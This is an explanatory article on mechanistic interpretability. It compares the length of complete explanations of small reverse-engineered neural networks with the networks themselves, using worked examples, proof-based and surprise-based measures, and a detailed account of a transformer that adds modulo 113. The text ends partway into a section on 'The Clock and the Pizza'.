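# How long the explanations of fully reverse-engineered small neural networks are, compared with the networks

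## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a small network completely?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These include weights, which multiply their inputs, and biases, which add a constant. Training starts from random values and changes them a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network therefore follows a procedure that no person wrote and that usually isn't known.

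*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a network computes its output. Researchers in this field examine the network's parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers that a given input produces, whereas behavioural study looks only at inputs and outputs. According to the survey, mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. A researcher may find one route by which a network produces some behaviour and miss the others.

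Researchers have got much further with a handful of very small networks, trained on tasks such as adding two numbers or finding the largest in a list. Some claim to have explained a network completely, so we can ask how long such an explanation is compared with the network.

### The parts of a network

Most of these networks output a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit counts as the network's choice.

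Many of these small networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which in these networks are mostly numbers or symbols. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a list of, say, 32 or 128 numbers), and each later layer adds its output to that vector. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. For each position, it computes positive weights that sum to one and uses them to average information from the positions it can read. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In small networks this function is usually ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. At the end, an unembedding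 matrix turns the final vector into logits.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, the hidden state. At each step it multiplies the old hidden state by one matrix and the new input by another, adds the results, and applies ReLU. After the last item, a third matrix turns the hidden state into logits. If the hidden state has two numbers, each input item is one number, and there are two possible answers, the three matrices hold 4, 2 and 4 weights, so the network has 10 parameters.

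Anyone who has the parameters can carry out this arithmetic for any input, but the parameters don't show why it gives the right answer.

### Working backwards from the weights

Reverse engineering is the search for that reason. In a 2021 definition quoted in *Mechanistic?* (2024), Elhage and colleagues liken the work to turning a compiled program back into source code a person can read. Unlike most compiled programs, though, a trained network never had readable source code, and nothing guarantees that a short readable version exists. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat it as a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on inputs outside their training data. They argue that the project is intractable without this conjecture.

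Much of a small transformer is plain matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply together matrices that act one after another to get a single table of each input token's effect on each logit. If the large entries lie along the diagonal, that part of the network copies tokens. If the entries rise and fall at regular intervals, sine and cosine waves may describe the table better than its individual numbers do. From such patterns the researcher can guess the network's algorithm, then test the guess by altering the network, for instance by deleting the parts the algorithm doesn't use and checking whether the network stays accurate. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their account of a modular addition network this way, and also replaced components of the network with the corresponding pieces of their algorithm.

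Networks trained on algorithmic tasks are easier to reverse-engineer completely, partly because the right answer is known. A researcher can check every output and has some idea what to look for. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that people usually build machine-learning models for problems that have no known algorithmic solution, which leaves the researcher without a candidate algorithm to look for.

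The set of possible inputs is often small enough to list, too. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. One that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. A computer can run either network on every possible input and measure its accuracy exactly. Some algorithmic tasks have too many inputs for this. The number of possible lists to sort grows quickly with their length, and some recurrent networks take arbitrary real numbers as input. But even those networks can be small enough for a person to look at every weight.

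Researchers who know the textbook algorithm risk finding it because they expected it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on modular arithmetic do not all use the same algorithm, and that some use procedures more complicated than either of the two named in the title.

### Three things that go by the name of "explanation"

Consider an invented network with six weights. It takes two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 9, and is supposed to output the larger. It has two hidden units and, to keep the arithmetic short, a single output in place of logits, which one rounds to the nearest whole number:

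- first unit = ReLU(1.04a − 1.01b)
- second unit = ReLU(0.02a + 0.98b)
- output = 1 × first unit + 1 × second unit

One possible explanation of this network is an algorithm statement, which describes the procedure that the network approximates. Here, the procedure is to take b and, if a is larger, add the difference. The formula is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), which fits on one line and includes none of the six weights.

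One might instead ask a researcher for the mapping, which ties the steps of the algorithm to places in the network. The first unit computes how much a exceeds b, the second carries b, and the output weights add the two together. In numbers, the mapping is the claim that the weights 1.04, −1.01, 0.02, 0.98, 1 and 1 stand in for 1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require both the algorithm (the "what") and the mapping (the "where") for a mechanistic explanation.

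Neither of them is enough to work out how often the network is right. That also requires an account of what the weights do beyond the algorithm. When a is at least as large as b, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, and the output is 1.06a − 0.03b, which is too high by 0.06a − 0.03b. Rounding gives the wrong answer once this error reaches one half, which happens only for (9, 0), where the output is 9.54, and (9, 1), where it is 9.51. When b is larger, the first unit is zero and the output is too low by 0.02 × (b − a), which is never more than 0.18. The network is therefore right on 98 of the 100 possible pairs. It fails on (9, 0) but succeeds on (0, 9), a difference that can't be predicted from the phrase "the larger of two numbers".

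That derivation used every weight in the network, so it is no shorter than the network itself. Replacing the individual deviations with a single summary would make it much shorter: the output weights are exact, and each of the other four weights is within 0.04 of its ideal value. This summary is true, but it guarantees the right answer on only 52 of the 100 pairs, because it must also cover the case where the deviations all push in the worst direction. The other 46 correct answers depend on the actual deviations.

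Small deviations like these, with no known pattern, are structureless error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found such errors outside the toy example, in trained transformers, and name them as a main obstacle to short proofs about what a network does. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) include them when measuring the length of a description of a network's behaviour, by adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to make it match the network.

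Researchers differ on how much of this an explanation must contain to count as complete. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" of their network, and support this with patterns in the weights and activations and with the deletion experiments. This evidence makes a strong case for an algorithm statement and its mapping. In contrast, in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks published as test cases by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, an explanation amounts to an estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from the network's structure rather than sampled from its outputs. By that standard, the one-line formula for the invented network would hardly count, but the derivation of 98 out of 100 would.

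ARC suspects that "lingering philosophical confusion" about the words "explanation" and "full understanding" is one reason so few people work on complete explanations. It seems best, then, to reserve "full explanation" for an account of the weights from which one can derive the network's performance. Even an accurate statement of the network's algorithm is only part of such an account.

### Faithfulness

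The larger of two numbers also equals a + ReLU(b − a). This formula gives the same result as the earlier one for every pair, so only the network's internal values can show which one it uses. For a = 2 and b = 7, a network using the second formula would have one unit holding the difference, 5, and another holding 2. The invented network's units hold 0 and 6.9, close to the 0 and 7 expected under the first formula.

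Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated range of inputs. The word "faithful" on its own is best kept for explanatory faithfulness, the stricter of the two.

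Even a match with the network's internals may not settle which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and kept the networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, they found many subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and several valid interpretations of what the units in one subnetwork did. They also tested two different algorithms as explanations of the whole network, and both scored perfectly on the standard test of whether an algorithm matches the internals.

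Some of this latitude probably comes from the tests, which treat each group of activations as a 0 or a 1 and ignore finer differences. An explanation that has to reproduce the network's actual numbers, including its errors, has less room to be wrong in this way. Still, the problem has come up in published work on larger networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two studies of the same group-multiplication task, whose accounts of the mechanism looked valid but contradicted each other.

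### Why length matters

A list of all the weights, together with the rules of arithmetic, is a complete and exact description of any network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody who has such a list feels they understand how the network works. They think the list lacks compactness, which meaningful understanding has so far required. For example, noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 255,168 different games, yet a strategy of just three rules never loses. They know of no such short set of rules for Go, where any small set leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. They suspect that networks with broad abilities are more like Go, because most of what those networks contain comes from a world that does not compress well. If they are right, whether a short explanation exists depends on the task at least as much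 as on the skill of the person looking for one.

Length also matters in practice because people want explanations partly to check claims about a network, such as that it never fails on a certain kind of input. If the explanation contains as many separate numbers as the network, someone has to verify each one against the weights and then still work out how they combine. Running the network on every input might be less work. It certainly would be for the invented network, whose lookup table, which lists each input with its output, has only 100 rows. The table for finding the largest of four numbers has 16.8 million rows, so a good explanation could save work there.

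Shortness alone is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. "It outputs the larger number" is the shortest possible description of the invented network, but it is wrong on two pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The length of an explanation means little until we know how much of the network's behaviour it accounts for, and "length" could refer to lines of text, free numbers, bits or steps of computation.

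The small networks that researchers have studied most closely with these aims include the following:

- transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, from Nanda and colleagues;
- networks that multiply the elements of a group (a set with a multiplication-like operation, such as the ways of rearranging five objects), from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*;
- transformers that find the largest of four numbers, from Gross and colleagues;
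- transformers that put a list of numbers in order, the subject of Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, and others that check whether brackets match;
- the recurrent networks and transformers of AlgZoo, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

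## How can the length of an explanation be measured?

Researchers have measured explanations of small networks in four ways: by the length of the stated algorithm, the number of values the explanation leaves unspecified, the computation needed to verify a guarantee, and surprise in bits. An explanation can be short by one measure and long by another. Most of these measures can be tried on the small invented network from the previous section, whose six weights find the larger of two digits for 98 of the 100 possible pairs.

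### The length of the statement

The simplest measure is the length of the written algorithm, or of a program that carries it out, in lines, symbols or bits. For the invented network, the algorithm is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), which is about a dozen symbols long. The count depends on the language, since the writer has to define ReLU if readers may not know it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of an explanation's simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities the explanation posits. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, given the background theory the reader already has. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They warn that the measures can rank the same explanations differently, and that parsimony counts a very complicated entity the same as a very simple one.

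A statement can also be short because it leaves out everything of interest. Jason Gross, the lead author of the work on compact proofs, gave an example when Filan (2025) interviewed him in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. If a network finds the maximum of a list perfectly, then "it computes max" compresses the network about as much as possible, but it only describes what the network does, not how it does it.

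Scoring faithfulness alone fails in the opposite way. Gross's example is causal scrubbing, a test in which researchers randomise the parts of a network that an explanation treats as unimportant and check whether the behaviour survives. The whole network, offered as an explanation of itself, passes perfectly because it leaves nothing to randomise. Counting the nodes in the explanation doesn't solve the problem, because someone could propose a single node whose computation is "run the whole network". So the length of a statement should be reported with a measure of its faithfulness, such as the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network (98 of 100 here) or, better, how well its steps match the network's activations.

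### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues define unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters needed to describe a network's behaviour fully, assuming that the explanation's structural claims are correct. To compute it, they divide the network's computation into white boxes, whose structure the explanation supplies, and black boxes, which can only be described by listing the output for each input. They then add up the number of values needed to describe each black box. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers contributes 2 × 64 = 128.

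If we treat the invented network as a black box, its unexplained dimensionality is 100, one output for each pair. If we accept that it consists of two ReLU units and a weighted sum, only the six weights remain unexplained. If we also accept that both output weights are exactly 1, four remain.

The difference is very large for larger input spaces. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 parameters in its matrices. Treated as a black box, it assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ (about a billion) free numbers in total. By this measure, an explanation can be far longer than the network it explains.

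The weakness of unexplained dimensionality is that it assumes the explanation's structure is correct. If we assume that the invented network computes the maximum exactly, there are no numbers left to read off, but the explanation is wrong about two pairs. A low unexplained dimensionality therefore means little unless the assumed structure is also tested. Gross and colleagues test it by reporting the accuracy that each explanation allows them to prove.

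### The computation needed to verify a bound

In their set-up, a proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a written argument that, for any weights, the network's true accuracy is at least that number.

For the invented network, the program could check the weights against the earlier summary (two exact, four within 0.04 of their ideal values) and return 52% if they match and 0% otherwise. The argument would show that 52% is safe for any weights that pass. Checking takes six comparisons, while running the network on every pair takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations.

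Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the amount of computation needed to run the program. They leave out the written argument because it is much smaller than the list of parameters. They report the computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, and also as a growth rate, such as whether the amount of computation rises with the square or the cube of the number of tokens.

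The measure counts the work of checking a proof but not the work of finding it. For example, some of the proofs split a matrix into simpler parts using singular value decomposition, a standard method. The measure then includes only the work of confirming that the parts have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix.

This measure is used together with bound tightness, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. For the invented network, tightness is 52/98, or about 0.53. The measure would be useless without tightness, because a proof that a network is at least 0% accurate requires no computation and holds for every network.

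Proofs can also be compared with a baseline that requires no insight into the network, which is to check only some of the inputs. Running the network on half of its inputs takes half the work of the brute-force proof and guarantees about half of the true accuracy. On a graph of tightness against work, these partial checks form a straight line from the trivial proof to the brute-force proof, and an explanation improves on this baseline only if its proof lies above the line. The proofs in the six comparisons above lie well above it, with about half of the tightness for half a per cent of the work. In general, proofs that take less work give looser bounds, as Gross and colleagues found for their transformers, so comparing two proofs by work alone is fair only if they guarantee about the same accuracy.

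A program that proves a useful guarantee about a network generally has to read every parameter at least once, because a weight it never reads could have any value, including one that ruins every answer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) count the operations needed for an MLP, whose number of weights is roughly its width, m, times the length of the vectors it works on, d. Running the MLP on n inputs takes on the order of n × m × d operations. The ideal, which they call the information-theoretic limit, is m × d + n, or one pass over the weights and one over the inputs. Their networks add modulo 59, so n is 59² = 3,481, and the brute-force check goes through the MLP's weights 3,481 times, while an ideal proof would go through them about once.

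Gross gave Filan the same target for the work of checking an explanation, the parameter count plus the number of data points, whereas the work of brute force scales with their product. Checking could take less work than that sum only if some of the weights were already known to be irrelevant.

Verification therefore cannot take far fewer operations than the network has parameters, however simple the algorithm is. A proof that takes about one operation per parameter is close to the best possible result, and is not evidence that the network resists compression. Gross thinks that at this limit most of the remaining work is showing that these particular weights do what the explanation says. The account of how anything could perform the task may be much shorter.

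He also points out that this method measures the trace of the computation over all inputs, not the size of the network. Someone could rewrite a network as a much wider one in which only a few units are active on any given input. The wider network would take more space to write down but do less computation on each input, so a proof about it might be shorter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes a similar point about VPD, a method that divides a network's weights into components and looks for a short description of the ones that matter on each input. It cautions that the length of this description is "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation.

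### Surprise in bits

ARC thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks, because a proof must allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. A mechanistic estimate is more permissive because it accounts for every pattern that someone has pointed out and treats everything else as random. People reason this way when they say that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Such a conclusion may change if someone points out another pattern.

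ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a way to score explanations of this kind:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, or equivalently its free parameters. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation. These terms correspond to proof length and bound tightness respectively, but because they share a unit, one can add them to get a total that already accounts for fidelity.

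ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, and each receives all eight inputs. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, that reduces the eight values to one. A final OR gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

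With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so the total surprise is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or 256 bits.

Suppose we notice that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and all of them together carry 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 more bit, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

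The next step is to describe the NOT gates. Every wire into a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, and the two outputs that enter the final gate form one more pair. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one partner has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Recording this takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation to 16. The pattern makes each value in the top half tend towards the opposite of its partner. The correlation is −1 for the pairs nearest the inputs and halves with each further layer, because we are still treating the choice of AND or OR as random, so it is −0.125 for the pair entering the final gate. The chance that this gate outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits. That reduction is just over the 15 bits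 added to the explanation, so the total falls slightly, to about 107.17 bits.

Finally, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and the reverse. Recording this for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits and completes the explanation. By De Morgan's law, NOT (x AND y) is the same as (NOT x) OR (NOT y), so with its inputs flipped and its gates swapped, the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

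Only the last of these explanations is a proof. Progress was also uneven. The pattern of NOT gates was real and essential, but it improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit until someone also noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates. A researcher who judged each discovery by its immediate effect on the score could easily have discarded the NOT pattern.

An explanation shorter than 23 bits is unlikely, because the circuit's builder chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its negation, so any further pattern would be a coincidence.

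### When is a lookup table good enough?

In this example, the 256-bit option amounts to a lookup table, which records each output and relies on no pattern. It is a poor explanation of the circuit because a 23-bit one exists. If a network has instead memorised 256 coin tosses, there is no pattern in the tosses to exploit, and perhaps none in how the network stores them. Under ARC's rule, the lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

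ARC applied this tolerance to a trained network with 10 parameters, accepting a largely case-by-case check with a surprise of around 40 bits as full understanding. It would not accept the same method for a much deeper network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

The bits in the weights matter because ARC defines full understanding as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Choosing one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation, and training cannot choose among more networks than the weights can represent. A network with 1,000 parameters stored in 32 bits each has therefore had at most 32,000 bits of optimisation. An explanation that needs more bits than the weights therefore cannot count as full.

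By this definition, the surprise of a full explanation is at most proportional to the parameter count, whereas the minimum verification cost is close to the parameter count. The true threshold for surprise is probably well below its maximum, since many settings of the weights would usually have worked equally well, but it is hard to say how far below. For the 10-parameter network, ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation.

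In practice, ARC uses an easier test. For a given amount of computation, ARC measures how close an estimate comes to the network's true performance and compares this with running the network on random inputs.

### Minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, an older principle from statistics. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. ARC notes that surprise accounting resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a related formula for choosing between statistical models.

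Surprise accounting scores explanations of a given circuit, whereas minimum description length only has to describe the data. Suppose the data are the 256 inputs to the circuit, each paired with the output TRUE. Minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or x OR (NOT x) if it has to consist of gates. That circuit summarizes the data very well, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit always outputs TRUE. A short statement of a trained network's algorithm can go wrong in the same way, by describing a simpler network with the same outputs.

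Both methods require first choosing a set of possibilities. Noticing the OR gate took 1 bit only because the calculation assumed that each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all of them had been equally likely, each of the eight facts about gates would have taken 4 bits instead of 1, and the final explanation would have been 47 bits long instead of 23. There is no standard rule for choosing the set, so explanations can be safely compared in bits only if they use the same one.

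### Different units

It is tempting to take the length of an explanation, divide it by the parameter count and call the result a compression ratio. What this division yields depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Unit | Partner for fidelity | Result of dividing by the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm statement | lines, symbols or bits | agreement with outputs or activations | no clear meaning for lines or symbols |
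| Unexplained dimensionality | free numbers | bound tightness | free numbers per parameter; can be far above 1 |
| Verification cost | FLOPs | bound tightness | operations per parameter; about 1 at best |
| Total surprise | bits | included in the total | bits per parameter; for full understanding, at most the bits that store one parameter |

Only unexplained dimensionality gives something like a true ratio to the network's parameter count, because both are counts of real numbers. The length of a statement and the surprise are measured in bits, so comparing either with the network means converting its parameters to bits, and the ratio then depends on the precision at which a computer stores each parameter.

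Dividing a length in one unit by a length in another is no better, because the units have no fixed conversion rate. Converting free numbers to bits depends on the precision needed: a weight takes one bit if only its sign matters, but may take 32 if every digit matters. Free numbers can't be converted to FLOPs at a fixed rate either, because a program can use the same number once or a million times. So if one study reports 23 bits and another reports four million operations, the first network doesn't necessarily have the shorter explanation.

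### Can a person read it?

None of these measures shows whether a person could understand the explanation. A verification program may run millions of operations that nobody will look at. ARC hopes to find explanations through an automatic search that adjusts their free parameters step by step to lower the total surprise, and nothing in that search favours explanations that make sense to people. Even the length of an algorithm's description depends heavily on the vocabulary that its writer and reader share.

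Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's frame of reference, so they split their measure of description length into a structural cost, which depends only on the model, and a subjective cost of interpreting its components. ARC largely concedes the point, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" as interpretability. It aims to estimate quantities such as the probability of a rare event, and an estimate can be accurate even if no person understands how it was produced.

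Gross defends a closer connection between short proofs and understanding. He told Filan that finding a reasonably short proof requires understanding the network, and that whenever he got stuck compressing a proof, he discovered something he hadn't understood. He also sees an advantage in a measure that doesn't depend on human judgement. When OpenAI used one language model to label the neurons of another in words, it was hard to tell how far to trust the labels. If an automated system produced a proof instead, anyone could grade it by its length and the tightness of its bound.

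The evidence for this connection is mixed. Gross and colleagues could read some facts off their proofs, such as that one path through the transformer contributes nearly the same amount whichever token comes last. But they also write that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Yip and colleagues had more success, arriving at a new account of a modular addition network while trying to reach the linear limit. In both cases, the understanding came from the people who looked for the proof. Someone who received only the finished program and its output would learn how accurate the network is, but little about why.

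## How short is the explanation of a transformer that adds modulo a prime?

The best-known explanation of a small network is of one that adds modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained this one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and became accurate on the rest only much later. Its input has three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and it produces a logit for each possible answer at the equals sign.

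### The algorithm

On a clock face with 113 hours, every number is an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so the hand ends at the sum's remainder after division by 113. The network adds the angles using their sines and cosines, which can be stored as entries in a vector.

It also uses several clock faces at once. A face with frequency k puts the number a at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round it k times. For each frequency, the algorithm runs as follows:

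1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and b into cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   - cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
   - sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. The output matrices score each candidate answer c:
   - cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

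The network then adds up the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only if c is the right answer.

The same steps are easy to follow by hand with modulus 7. Take 3 + 5, which is 8 and leaves a remainder of 1. With k = 1, each hour is a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees. The number 3 becomes the cosine −0.90 and the sine 0.43, while 5 becomes −0.22 and −0.97. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which belong to an angle of 51 degrees, the position of the number 1. Step 3 then gives these scores:

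| Candidate answer | 1 | 0 or 2 | 3 or 6 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer here, but that answer scores only 0.38 higher than the neighbouring candidates. With two frequencies the lead grows to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well on one frequency score badly on the other.

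With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency leaves a much smaller gap between the scores of the right answer and the closest wrong one. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost the same as the right answer. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores removes the false peak. Their main network uses five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). There are only 56 to choose from, since frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine.

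Four other networks that they trained in the same way, but from different random starting weights, each ended up with a different set of three or four key frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a two-layer fully connected network, traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. The task alone doesn't determine a network's frequencies, so an explanation of a particular network has to list them.

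### Counting the parameters

The published sizes of the matrices give the network's parameter count:

| Part of the network | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 114 tokens | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Embedding of three positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention: four heads with four matrices each | 16 × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| MLP input weights and biases | 512 × 128 + 512 | 66,048 |
| MLP output weights and biases | 128 × 512 + 128 | 65,664 |
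| Unembedding | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Total | | 226,816 |

The 114th token is the equals sign. Leaving it out of the embedding and unembedding would lower the total by 256.

The statement of the algorithm consists of the formula for the score, five key frequencies and five coefficients for how much each frequency counts. That is ten numbers, compared with the network's 226,816 parameters. Picking five frequencies out of 56 takes only about 22 bits.

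But being shorter than the network is a weak test of an explanation in this case, because a table of all the right answers is also far shorter, and anyone could write it without knowing how the network works. The complete table has only 12,769 entries, so the network has about 18 parameters for every entry. Since a + b equals b + a, 6,441 entries would be enough. The gap is wider in bits. Each entry takes just under 7 bits, so the full table takes about 87,000, while the parameters take 7.3 million if each is stored in 32 bits.

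Being shorter than the table is a better test, and the formula passes it easily. But "(a + b) mod 113" also passes, and it is even shorter and gives the same answers. Unlike that expression, the formula also predicts the logits. There are 113 logits for each pair, or 1,442,897 in all, and a table of them would be about six times as long as the list of parameters.

The explanation can be shorter because of the structure of addition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a few shared waves can represent the whole addition table, so the entries don't have to be stored separately. It also notes that a network need not follow the formula literally.

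The statement is also short only for someone who thinks to describe the network in waves and picks the right ones. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by adding exponents. This works because every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Once the numbers are relabelled by their exponents, the embedding contains only a few frequencies. Without the relabelling, the same weights seem to use a dense mixture of the waves that suit addition, which had led to the view that multiplication needs a different and less interpretable algorithm.

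### How well does the formula fit the network?

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five coefficients to their network. The resulting formula replaces 1.4 million numbers with ten and explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Explained variance is the share of the variation that a formula reproduces, so an exact match would score 100%.

They also checked the steps inside the network. Only six of the 56 frequencies appear noticeably in the embedding matrix, and later layers use only five of them significantly. To study the output, they multiplied the last two matrices into a single table of each neuron's effect on each logit. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size. The MLP activations that feed each wave should be proportional to cos(wₖ(a + b)) or sin(wₖ(a + b)). Across the ten waves, this relationship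 explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in those activations.

The fit is looser for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, sines and cosines of one frequency and their products explain more than 85% of each neuron's variance.

The other evidence comes from deleting or replacing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, a penalty that rises as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. The intact network has a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷:

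| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the MLP's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-term formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency does no harm. This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers almost entirely from the key frequencies.

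The cases in which the loss falls are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues take them as confirmation, and they do confirm which parts produce the right answers. But a formula that does the task better than the network describes a cleaner network than the one that training produced. The network's loss is about five times the formula's, and the difference must come from the 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out. The formula also assumes that the MLP performs its step, without showing how.

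The explanation becomes much longer once it includes where in the network things happen. The table of neurons' effects on logits has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. Describing it with ten waves still takes 512 numbers per wave, one for the strength of each neuron's contribution, or 5,120 in all. That is about 11 times fewer than the full table but far more than ten, and it covers only the last step.

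Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with other moduli, two layers or different amounts of training data. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and generalised used some version of the algorithm. For most of these networks, the formula explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits, but it explained 63.9% for one that was trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two key frequencies. All of them were more than 99.95% accurate, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that a network follows the formula closely.

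### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock and describe another that also adds correctly. They used modulus 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose constant attention gives a and b equal weight.

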